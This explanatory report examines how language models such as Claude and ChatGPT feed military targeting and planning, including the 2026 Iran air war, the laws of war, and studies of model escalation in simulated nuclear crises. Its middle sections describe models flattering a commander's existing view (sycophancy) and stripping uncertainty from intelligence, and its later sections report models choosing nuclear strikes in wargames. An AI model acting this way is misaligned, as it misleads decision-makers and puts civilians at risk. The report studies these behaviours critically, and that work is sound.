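# Language models in combat operations: miscalculation, warfighting error and the erosion of the laws of war

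## What language models do in military operations, and what the law requires of an attack

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems trained on text that answer in text and can also use other software. The United States began to bring one onto its classified military networks in late 2024, and American staff used it in the air war against Iran that the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026. Staff officers use such models to summarise intelligence, answer questions about a battlefield and draft plans. People still approve the strikes, but a bad answer from a model can influence what they approve.

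Using language models in combat could lead leaders to misjudge an adversary, cause forces to strike the wrong target, or weaken the rules that protect civilians. Telling these harms apart takes some knowledge of what the models do and what the law requires of the people who use them.

### From image recognition to language models

Militaries used AI long before today's chatbots. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report by a Harvard study group, traces military AI to software that planned the transport of American troops and supplies in the 1990s. The better-known starting point is 2017, when the Pentagon founded Project Maven to find objects of interest in drone video that nobody had time to watch.

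Project Maven relied on computer vision. Engineers train a model on labelled images so that it can draw boxes around objects in new frames and attach labels such as "truck". Because the output is so narrow, testers can check it by running the model on ten thousand frames in which people have already marked the trucks, then counting the misses. Data-fusion software instead puts radar tracks, video, intercepted signals and written reports, each in its own format, on one map.

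A language model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. Given a question and a stack of reports, it writes an answer one token at a time. If developers have connected it to other software, it can also write commands, such as a database search. The same model can translate an intercepted message, summarize a file and outline a plan, though nobody built it specifically for any of those tasks.

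That breadth makes a language model hard to test. There is no single correct way to summarize a document, and a fluent summary can leave out important information. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, add that the older systems stay fixed once fielded while language models change constantly, so a single round of testing before deployment no longer establishes much about how a system will perform. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy makes the problem worse by requiring the department to adopt the newest commercial models within 30 days of release.

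### Where the language model sits in Maven

The Maven Smart System now combines all of this software in one platform, which the data company Palantir built for the US military out of Project Maven. It is a decision-support system, which gives a commander information or recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. The most detailed public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

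None of the steps in that account needs a language model. The platform gathers intelligence feeds onto a shared map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box. A user selects one, and a recommendation algorithm proposes aircraft or launchers that could hit it and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

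A separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, adds the language model. One of its tools lets staff ask questions about documents they upload. Another gives assistants access to an organisation's own data and software, and a third lets people who cannot program build small functions that run on a language model. Staff also use a model to look up the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies. Al-Monitor (2026) noted in April that plain-language queries had opened Maven to people without specialist training. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said that Maven had more than 100,000 users by September, up from about 50,000 in January.

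The model in that layer was Anthropic's Claude until this year, when the Pentagon replaced it after a contract dispute over limits on its use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said Maven had made the change "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Most of what the public knows about language models in the Iran war therefore concerns a model that Maven no longer runs. Its successors do the same jobs but may have different error rates.

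### One target, from first report to assessment

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target, through checking and approval, to the strike and the assessment afterwards. Suppose an American command suspects an enemy of keeping anti-ship missiles in a warehouse near a port.

Computer vision first picks out lorries at the loading dock in satellite images. An analyst then asks a language model what else the command has on the address, and the model searches two years of reports and returns a one-page summary. Searching and summarising reports is the best-attested use of language models in military operations. A source familiar with Claude's military work told CBS News that its main task was to sift through large amounts of intelligence reporting and find what was relevant faster than an analyst could.

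Next the analyst assembles the strike file, which records what the building is, who uses it, what stands next to it and why destroying it would matter. A model that can summarise reports can also write this file, though officials have not said that any model did so in Iran. The warehouse then joins a list of other candidates. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can have Maven with Claude list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. He does not make clear whether the language model does the ranking or passes the request to Maven's older algorithms, which matters to anyone looking for the source of a bad list.

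Staff now prepare courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. They might propose a cruise missile strike at night, a smaller bomb dropped from an aircraft, an attack on the lorries once they are on the open road, or further surveillance. A Pentagon spokesperson confirmed that the Maven software can go through libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

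The next step is review. The warehouse is a deliberate target, meaning one that planners pick in advance. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers describe the usual safeguards for such targets. Military lawyers examine the standing target list, and reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems off, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. A language model has no formal part in this review, but it may have written the documents the reviewers read.

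After a strike, someone has to judge whether it worked. Klare describes a system that reads the damage reports and produces a new target list within minutes, so a mistake in assessing one strike can affect which targets are chosen for the next.

### Adviser, planner, agent

A language model can play three roles along that path. As an adviser, it summarises information or answers questions, and a person does the planning. As a planner, it produces the ranked list or the course of action, and a person approves, amends or rejects it. As an agent, it acts through other software without waiting for approval of each step. Public debate often fails to distinguish these roles, and the evidence for them varies widely.

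The advisory role is not in serious doubt. Albergotti's sources and the one who spoke to CBS News say that Claude scans and summarises documents. The volume of use is consistent with this. Breaking Defense reported that daily use of Maven reached about 20 billion tokens at one point in the war. Divided among 50,000 to 100,000 users, that is 200,000 to 400,000 tokens each, which is around or above the article's figure for a heavy day's use by one civilian power user. Token counts normally include the text given to a model as well as the text it produces, so long intelligence files would raise the number quickly.

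Accounts of the role language models played in planning conflict. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Albergotti's sources say that Central Command had compiled its target list over decades, that software helped match weapons to the targets, and that a larger planning role for language models still lay in the future. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) likewise treats Maven as the important system and Claude as one component. The narrower account looks better supported for the opening strikes, because the US does not need a language model to find fixed military sites of the kind it has tracked for years. But the Pentagon's own statement about drafted courses of action shows that language models do have a planning role. How often commanders adopted such drafts is unknown, because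 the department declined to give examples from the war.

AI agents are the newest part. The Pentagon unveiled Agent Network on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, states in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The department's AI office, CDAO, describes a broader scope in its project list, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from detection to strike. These descriptions can both be true if a person approves each strike and agents do the work around it. The department had set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, but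 Kane and Chaudhry found in August that it had missed the deadline and made no statement on the projects' progress. Agent Network is therefore best described as launched but unproven. Simpler agents are already available through Maven, which lets staff build assistants for routine tasks. There is no public evidence that a language model has released a weapon on its own.

Model-written text may reach a planning staff through ordinary office work, without anyone having decided to use a model for targeting. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal, on 31 August. One official told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence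 institute RUSI, warns that tools this common across office and mission systems become normal and can push out human consideration for the sake of speed.

Little is documented about military use of language models outside the United States, and much of what commentators cite is about other systems. CSIS notes that NATO allies use Maven. The Belfer Center describes Israel's Lavender and Gospel as data-processing systems that pick out targets using satellite imagery, intercepts and drone footage. Ukraine used another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence during the liberation of Kherson. These are cases of machine-assisted targeting and data fusion, so their lessons apply only partly to language models. The same report's Chinese example does involve a language model, a DeepSeek model that researchers at Xi'an Technological University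 used to generate military simulations. That research doesn't show what Chinese commanders have in the field, though secrecy may hide a good deal.

### The military case for using them

Armed forces have long collected more information than they can read. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through the images the firm collects in a day. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that his people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

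The second argument is that fewer staff are needed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The third is speed. In Iran, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Klare reports that American officers value this pace because it keeps an enemy from rebuilding what it has lost.

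These are real advantages, but most of the numbers don't measure the effect of language models. The 85 years of images are a problem for computer vision, and Cukor's 97 percent is a problem for data fusion. The exercises largely predate November 2024, when Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks. The one figure specific to language models is a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. It comes from an anonymous official at the agency that runs the Pentagon's image-recognition work. The rapid growth in users suggests that staff find the tools worth having, but it doesn't show that the plans are any better.

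Supporters also argue that language models can improve accuracy. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, argues that people and machines each make mistakes and that each can catch the other's. A program that reads everything might notice what a tired analyst overlooks. Albergotti makes this point about the school in Minab, which appeared in public listings and which a US missile hit on the first day of the war. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the force using some of the time it saves for checking, and a command could instead use all of it on more targets.

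### What the law requires of an attack

The laws of war are the treaties and custom that govern conduct in armed conflict. The fullest written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Three of its rules matter here, and each applies to the warehouse at a different moment.

Distinction allows a force to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Article 48 states the basic rule, and Article 51(2) forbids making civilians the object of attack. Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for objects. The warehouse must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If the missiles left last month and a furniture firm has moved in, the warehouse fails the test, even if the old reports were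 accurate when written. If there is doubt whether a normally civilian place, such as a house or a school, has a military use, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it does not.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. No formula determines what is excessive. The test is what a commander could expect beforehand, not how many people actually die. The legal judgement therefore depends heavily on the estimate of who lives near the target, which a language model may have drafted.

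Article 57 lists the precautions, or duties of care, that apply to an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. How much they must do depends largely on the meaning of "feasible", which lawyers generally read as what is practicable at the time, including military considerations. The article sets no minimum time for verification. It places the duty on people, who remain responsible for it when they use a model.

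The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind it as a party. Israel and Iran are not parties either. All three are bound by customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do out of a sense of legal duty. The United States accepts much of the protocol's content as custom, though not all of its wording, and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* sets out distinction, proportionality and precautions for American forces. Customary law is weaker than a treaty text in one respect, because it depends on what states continue to do and accept.

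### Miscalculation, warfighting error and norm erosion

A miscalculation is a deliberate decision about force that is based on a false estimate of an adversary or of the consequences. Any force used does what the commander intended. A warfighting error is an act of force that does not do what the people responsible for it intended, such as a strike on a misidentified building. Either can lead to escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict.

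Warfighting errors and miscalculations can both involve false beliefs, but the beliefs are about different things. If planners are wrong about what they are hitting, as when they misidentify a building, the strike is a warfighting error. If they are right about the target but wrong about what the enemy intends or how it will respond, the decision is a miscalculation.

Norm erosion is a lasting decline in what armed forces and states expect of one another under the laws of war, whether or not the written rules change. It is a trend across many decisions, and it can occur even when every missile hits its intended target.

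Miscalculation, warfighting error and the erosion of the laws of war can all happen without a language model. Stale databases produced wrong targets, and governments misread their rivals, long before language models existed. To blame a model, one has to show what it added, such as a false sentence in a summary or a pace of work that left nobody time to read the file.

Three invented cases show how the definitions work. In the first, a language model summarises a month of intercepts in a brief that predicts an imminent attack by a neighbour's navy. The commander orders a strike that sinks the navy's missile boats in harbour, but the neighbour had been preparing for an exercise. This is only a miscalculation, because the boats were correctly identified and the missiles hit them.

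In the second, a coalition's target lists grow longer every month because software now drafts the files. Its lawyers used to spend an hour reviewing each file, but after a year they spend two minutes. Every target turns out to be military. Other armed forces notice that nobody objects and cut their own reviews to match, until officers everywhere understand a feasible check to mean two minutes. No strike went wrong and no one misjudged an enemy, but the duty to verify has shrunk, which is an example of norm erosion.

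The third case involves both kinds of error. A model writes a strike file that describes a building in an enemy capital as a command post, relying on a report from before the building became a clinic. In a second draft for the commander, it predicts that the enemy will not retaliate for the loss of one command post, but the enemy's leaders have already decided to retaliate for any strike on the capital, whatever it hits. The missile kills patients, which is a warfighting error, and the war widens because of the miscalculation about retaliation. Fresh satellite images might have saved the clinic, but they would not have revealed the leaders' decision.

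## Miscalculation: how a model can give commanders a false picture

A miscalculation is a decision about force that rests on a false belief. Misperception is a broader term. In *War and Misperception* (1988), Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, uses it to cover inaccurate inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgements of how others will react, whether or not anyone acts on them.

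Jervis describes two ways misreading an adversary can lead to war. An aggressor may underestimate others' willingness to fight, as Hitler did with Britain in the summer of 1939. Or two states may overestimate each other's hostility until they fight over differences they could have settled. Jervis thinks overestimates of hostility are more common, partly because leaders who want peace assume everyone can see that they do. In 1950, as American troops moved towards the Chinese border in Korea, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of Chinese intervention because he thought China knew the United States was no threat to it. When China did intervene, American leaders took this as proof of its constant hostility.

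Some false beliefs do not change whether a country goes to war. Jervis argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would still have gone to war, only sooner. Likewise, a model's false statement causes a miscalculation only if someone believes it and would otherwise have decided differently.

### Accident, deliberate escalation and a 20 percent risk

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the research institute RAND, describes three ways escalation happens. In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a line. In inadvertent escalation, it acts intentionally but doesn't realize it is crossing a line that matters to the adversary. Accidental escalation results from something nobody intended, as when German bombers hit London by mistake on 24 August 1940.

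The London raid was a warfighting error, because nobody had decided to bomb the city. The American advance in Korea was a miscalculation that led to inadvertent escalation. Deliberate escalation involves a miscalculation only if the leader's estimate was unsound. The RAND study treats escalation in response to a false report as a mixed case with some features of an accident. In August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin spent hours defending themselves against an attack that never took place, and the United States responded with air strikes on North Vietnamese naval facilities. This counts as a miscalculation because leaders chose to strike based on a false belief about what the enemy had done. The incident is the closest historical parallel to what a model's bad summary might cause.

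Leaders have a chance to stop before a crisis becomes a war. *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, finds few wars that began without policymakers' authorisation and many crises in which leaders held back. During the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, the United States did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane. This makes runaway accidents less of a worry, but because the decision rests with leaders, it is more important that what they read is accurate.

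Suppose advisers correctly tell a president that there is a 20 percent chance an adversary will answer a limited strike by attacking an American base. The president accepts the risk and orders the strike, and the adversary attacks the base. The president has lost a gamble but did not miscalculate, because the decision rested on a correct estimate. Jervis points out that if someone expects a thing to happen nine times out of ten, one failure does not show that the judgement was wrong. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 although its army put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its forces. Japan won, but losing would not have made its estimate any worse.

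If the president treated 20 percent as zero, however, or if the evidence supported 60 percent, that would be a miscalculation even if the adversary did nothing. Nobody can tell from one crisis whether 20 percent was the right number. Judging that requires comparing a long record of forecasts with events, and leaders rarely have such a record for decisions about war.

### Invented statements and old facts

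Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI often do not apply to another. For a language model, the simplest failure is a statement that its sources do not support. For example, a staff officer might ask a model to summarize forty reports in one page. No report names the unit that crossed a river, but the model writes that it was the 4th Brigade, because that brigade appears often in the file and the sentence reads naturally. The commander sees only the summary, where the invented sentence looks like all the others. Omissions are even harder to notice. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) lists both problems and adds that a model cannot detect when relevant context is missing.

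The military literature describes this danger without measuring it. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) reports that a US Pacific Air Forces team used a model to summarise incoming mission reports, a job that takes several people weeks by hand. It warns that invented statements could be catastrophic if such summaries inform senior leaders' decisions, but it gives no error rate. WARBENCH, a military benchmark, tests models with missing and contradictory intelligence, though mainly to see whether their recommendations are lawful.

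*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), a civilian test of one kind of unsupported statement, gave twelve models sets of web pages about fictional subjects. In 100 of the sets, every page depended on a single unreliable origin. GPT-4o-mini presented the claim as established in 96 of these cases, GPT-4o in 72 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did. Among the six worst models, 79 percent of the answers that treated the claim as fact cited agreement between several sources. The sources did not independently agree, so those answers would mislead a reader about the evidence even if the claim were true.

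A model can mislead commanders without inventing anything, by presenting old information as current. When it searches an archive, a detailed report from last year may match the question better than yesterday's two-line update. If the model then writes that a brigade "is deployed" on the border, the reader has no reason to suspect that the brigade left in the spring. A model may also answer from its training data, which stops at a certain date.

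A model may notice that a fact is out of date and still rely on it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wallat and colleagues from the same year, in which larger models could explain that a fact had changed but did not consistently use this in their final answers. That result comes from a civilian setting and doesn't show how often the error would occur with intelligence files. Printing the date of the underlying report beside each claim would at least let the reader spot outdated information.

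### Agreement with the user and the loss of doubt

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user's view instead of following the evidence. It can arise because developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people like to hear that they are right. If a commander who already expects an attack asks for signs that the enemy is preparing one, a sycophantic model might list those signs and leave out evidence of routine activity. The commander then grows more confident and assumes even more in the next question.

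If Jervis is right that leaders tend to overestimate hostility, a sycophantic model that agrees with them will more often push them towards war than away from it. His examples include John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, who saw a threatening motive in Soviet arms cuts in the mid-1950s. Such a model would have given Dulles better arguments for the same view.

There is little evidence on how sycophantic the newest models are in such work. The studies that established the tendency date from 2023 and 2024 and tested civilian models that developers have since replaced. Later work suggests related problems. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found in civilian experiments that models adopted a source's error more often when the error matched an answer they already found plausible. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models are less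 likely to explain a probability when the scenario is severe or the user's wording is anxious, both of which are likely in a military crisis.

There is better data on the loss of doubt, though again only from civilian text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports without changing their meaning. In one case, a report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray, and the rewrite stated it as the explanation. Averaged over four tasks, the share of rewrites that changed the expressed certainty ranged from 30 percent for GPT-5.4 nano to 49 percent for Llama 3.3. For news-style rewrites it reached 75 percent. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

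Repeated paraphrasing made this worse in the medical text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. Instructions to preserve the doubt reduced the distortion but did not remove it. Intelligence also passes through several rewrites, from the field report to the desk summary to the commander's brief.

These figures need some care because several of the five models are small and another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged the changes. Its verdicts matched the average human view better than a typical individual annotator's did, but the annotators often disagreed with one another. People also remove doubt when they summarise. Belem and colleagues cite earlier estimates that the media exaggerate around 30 percent of scientific findings. So a model may be no worse than a hurried staff officer, although one model can make the same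 kind of error in thousands of summaries a day.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a finding that people overestimate the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations make them more confident whether or not the answer is right.

### Three reports, one informant

A summary can also leave out doubt even when every sentence in it is accurate. Suppose the chance of an attack this week is 10 percent before any new intelligence comes in. Three reports then arrive, each four times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not.

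Bayes' rule gives the new chance. It is easiest to apply with odds, and 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. If the three reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by four:

1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, and 64 ÷ (64 + 9) ≈ 88 percent.

If all three repeat one source, the evidence counts only once:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9, and 4 ÷ (4 + 9) ≈ 31 percent.

Suppose instead that one informant spoke to an allied intelligence service, which told two others, and that each service sent its own cable with the informant's code number on it. A model condenses the cables into "Three reports from separate services point to an attack this week." The sentence is true, but it omits the code number, so an officer who reads it will naturally treat the reports as three pieces of evidence and put the chance of an attack at 88 percent. If the summary had added "all from one informant", the same officer would put it at 31 percent.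 A commander who would strike first if an attack were more likely than not would therefore strike after reading the model's summary, but would wait if it had mentioned the shared source.

Sources can also partly overlap. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built an abstract task in which the right answer can be calculated for any degree of overlap. At a correlation of 0.3 between reports from one source, three agreeing reports were worth about 1.7 independent ones. Applying that weight to the attack example gives about 54 percent. An officer therefore needs to know how much the sources overlap, and counting each source once would be too crude.

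Jiao and colleagues tested whether models notice that pages share a source when only the citation links reveal it. They wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only the links between pages. The pages traced back to one origin in one version and to two in the other. The table shows, for some of the models, how many times out of 100 cases the model presented the claim as established.

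| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only the first three responded strongly to the links. Sonnet and Haiku were almost never fooled when the original page sounded unreliable, but they often accepted a shared origin when it was worded neutrally. An informant's report in standard military format would also sound neutral.

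Another part of the study is closer to staff work because the final answer had to rely on a summary. When asked directly, GPT-4o flagged 97 of the 100 weakly sourced cases. But when it answered from its own summary, without the pages, it called the claim established in 76 cases. That number fell to 3 when its verdict on the sources was attached to the summary. The model could identify the weak sourcing, but this information was lost in its summaries. Jiao and colleagues ran this part only on four older OpenAI models, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. In any case, a required field for the origin of each claim is a simple remedy.

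Intelligence services that pass on the same tip will rarely use identical words, and models are worse at discounting repeated reports from one source when the wording differs. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed models false news reports about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21 percent of the claims after one report and 90 percent after three identical copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none when given a note that the three copies were reprints of a single story, but it accepted 36 percent when the three reports used different words, despite a similar note.

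The same gap between recognising a shared source and allowing for it appears when a model assesses medical research. In the tests by Krishna and colleagues, GPT-5.5 could always tell which of two papers came from a new clinical trial. But in a separate task covering three medical topics, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent support in all five attempts on each topic. Telling it to group papers by trial removed the error on two later topics.

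### Can models reduce misperception?

The argument for using models is that they can read everything, have no career at stake and will argue any side on request. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* claims that they can generate ideas without human bias or emotion. That may be fair for emotion, but the results on sycophancy and repeated reports make the claim about bias hard to accept.

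Shao and colleagues provide the best evidence for the optimists. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the evidence almost perfectly when they were given exactly how the reports were related. With the reports grouped by source, or with a note about the overlap, their answers fell within 0.001 of the correct probability in at least 2,970 of 2,976 cases. Most people would struggle to do this in their heads. Either model could probably calculate the 31 percent figure from the three cables if the file included the information about the informant.

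Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three reports from one fully shared source a weight of 2.9 instead of the correct 1, which would produce an estimate of about 86 percent in the attack example. When reports from one source had independent errors, telling the two strong models to count each source once made their answers less accurate, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. The task also gave the models the reliability of each report and the exact degree of overlap, which are usually unknown in real intelligence work.

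No comparable result exists for using a model to find contrary evidence in a real intelligence file, but staff could easily ask one for every report that fits an exercise better than an attack, then read the originals. A poor answer would mainly waste some reading time, provided that nobody treats an empty result as proof that no such reports exist.

A more ambitious use of a model is to have it argue the adversary's side. Jervis suggests that leaders might lose some of their misperceptions if they could hear the other side's deliberations. He cites a historian's view that even the most anti-Russian minister in Disraeli's cabinet would have found the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador reassuring. A model cannot supply the telegrams, but it can use whatever text it has to draft the case that a Russian minister might have made. Reading that case may remind a staff that its own moves look threatening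 from outside.

*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists simulated adversary reactions among possible uses, but the suggestion came from Microsoft's Copilot, itself a language model, and the paper does not test it. In Kenneth Payne's simulated crises, models forecast an opponent's moves, but the opponent is another model. A convincing test would give two groups of planners the same intelligence, use a model to argue the adversary's case to one group, and score both groups' forecasts against what the adversary then did. The test would have to repeat the model's part several times, because a model can produce a different case on each run.

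## Escalation in simulated crises

Armed forces have long used wargames to explore how an adversary might react. Players act as leaders or commanders in an invented conflict and decide what to do. A referee or a set of rules determines the consequences, and the players then decide again. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, distinguish games that train people from games that answer a research question. Both kinds are especially useful for nuclear war, because no two states have ever fought one. The games produce a record of human judgement, such as which intelligence a player ignored or how a team's discussion led it to strike, and organisers ask the players afterwards to explain their choices.

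League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, note in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that language models can play hundreds of games in hours, while human players would need months to play dozens. But every run of one model carries the same biases, so a thousand runs measure that model's behavior precisely without showing whether the model is right.

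Replacing people with computer models may also remove a source of restraint. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) found that players at RAND in the mid-1950s began to make moral judgements during a Cold War game, though the institution otherwise rarely discussed ethics. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) cites historical work reporting that when the American military later tried computer models in place of human players, play became more "rational" and involved more use of nuclear weapons.

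Models can also play against people. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which players from NATO countries faced a Russian team run by AI, which kept up enough pressure to affect their decisions. In most research on escalation, however, models play against other models.

### Two studies from 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for invented nations, while another model generated the consequences of their moves. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed a statistically significant initial escalation. Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers that appeared with most of the models. The same paper cites a 2025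 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results for 12 newer models.

Rivera's experiment doesn't show whether people in the same position would have escalated less. To compare people with models, Lamparth and colleagues recruited 107 national security experts, divided them into 21 teams and had them advise an American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the scenario, an American carrier group with a new AI-enabled weapon faces a large number of Chinese militia boats. The teams first recommended rules for opening fire. Whatever they recommended, they were then told that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and they had to plan a response. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then played the same game, with one model writing a whole team's discussion and decisions. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each experimental setup.

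The models resembled the human experts in many respects. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, and GPT-4 matched them on 8. The simulated teams were more willing than the human teams to escalate in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second. GPT-3.5 ordered fire on Chinese vessels in about 23 more games per hundred than GPT-4 did.

Lamparth and colleagues also found that telling the models to simulate a team of pacifists or of "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their decisions. The simulated advisers agreed with one another to a degree that the researchers called farcical. A model that cannot simulate disagreement among advisers is a poor substitute for a divided group. Later writers have sometimes overstated the study's main result by saying that models were more aggressive than people. The study supports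 that claim only for the first move, and only for two models that are now long out of date.

### Payne's tournament

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, made headlines with an experiment in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers (Payne 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

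The two states loosely follow the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while Beta has a much larger army and 347 warheads. Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. In one scenario, for example, mineral rights go to whichever side holds more territory on turn 15.

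On each turn, a model first writes an assessment of the situation and of how far it can trust its opponent. It then forecasts the opponent's next move. Finally, it signals what it intends to do and chooses an action, which may differ from the signal. Both sides make their choices simultaneously.

The 30 options form an escalation ladder. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their starting positions. Eleven apply diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The ten nuclear options begin with an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration and end with an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne assigned each option a number from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

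The side that chose the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, with some adjustments for nuclear weapons. A lead of five points wins the game. When a side takes a nuclear-level action, the program has a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that is one to three steps higher. These accidents represent technical failures, miscommunication or unauthorised acts. Only the affected side learns that it was an accident.

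### What the 95 percent refers to

In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side reached what Payne calls tactical use, which starts with a limited nuclear strike on a military target. In 16 games (76 percent), at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further. The figures for individual models are lower, because a game counts if either side escalates this far. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself twice.

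| Highest level reached, at least | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Games in which either side did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling | 14 of 14 (100%) | 14 of 14 (100%) | 13 of 14 (93%) | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| Tactical use | 12 of 14 (86%) | 11 of 14 (79%) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Strategic threat | 9 of 14 (64%) | 4 of 14 (29%) | 5 of 14 (36%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
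| All-out nuclear war | 0 of 14 (0%) | 1 of 14 (7%) | 2 of 14 (14%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |

Press accounts often confused the two kinds of figure. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that all the models used tactical weapons "repeatedly in nearly all simulations", but GPT-5.2 used them in 9 of its 14 places, and in only one of the six without a deadline. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied the 95 percent figure to signalling in its headline but to tactical use in its quotation from Payne. Both claims can be defended, because both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 percent of games.

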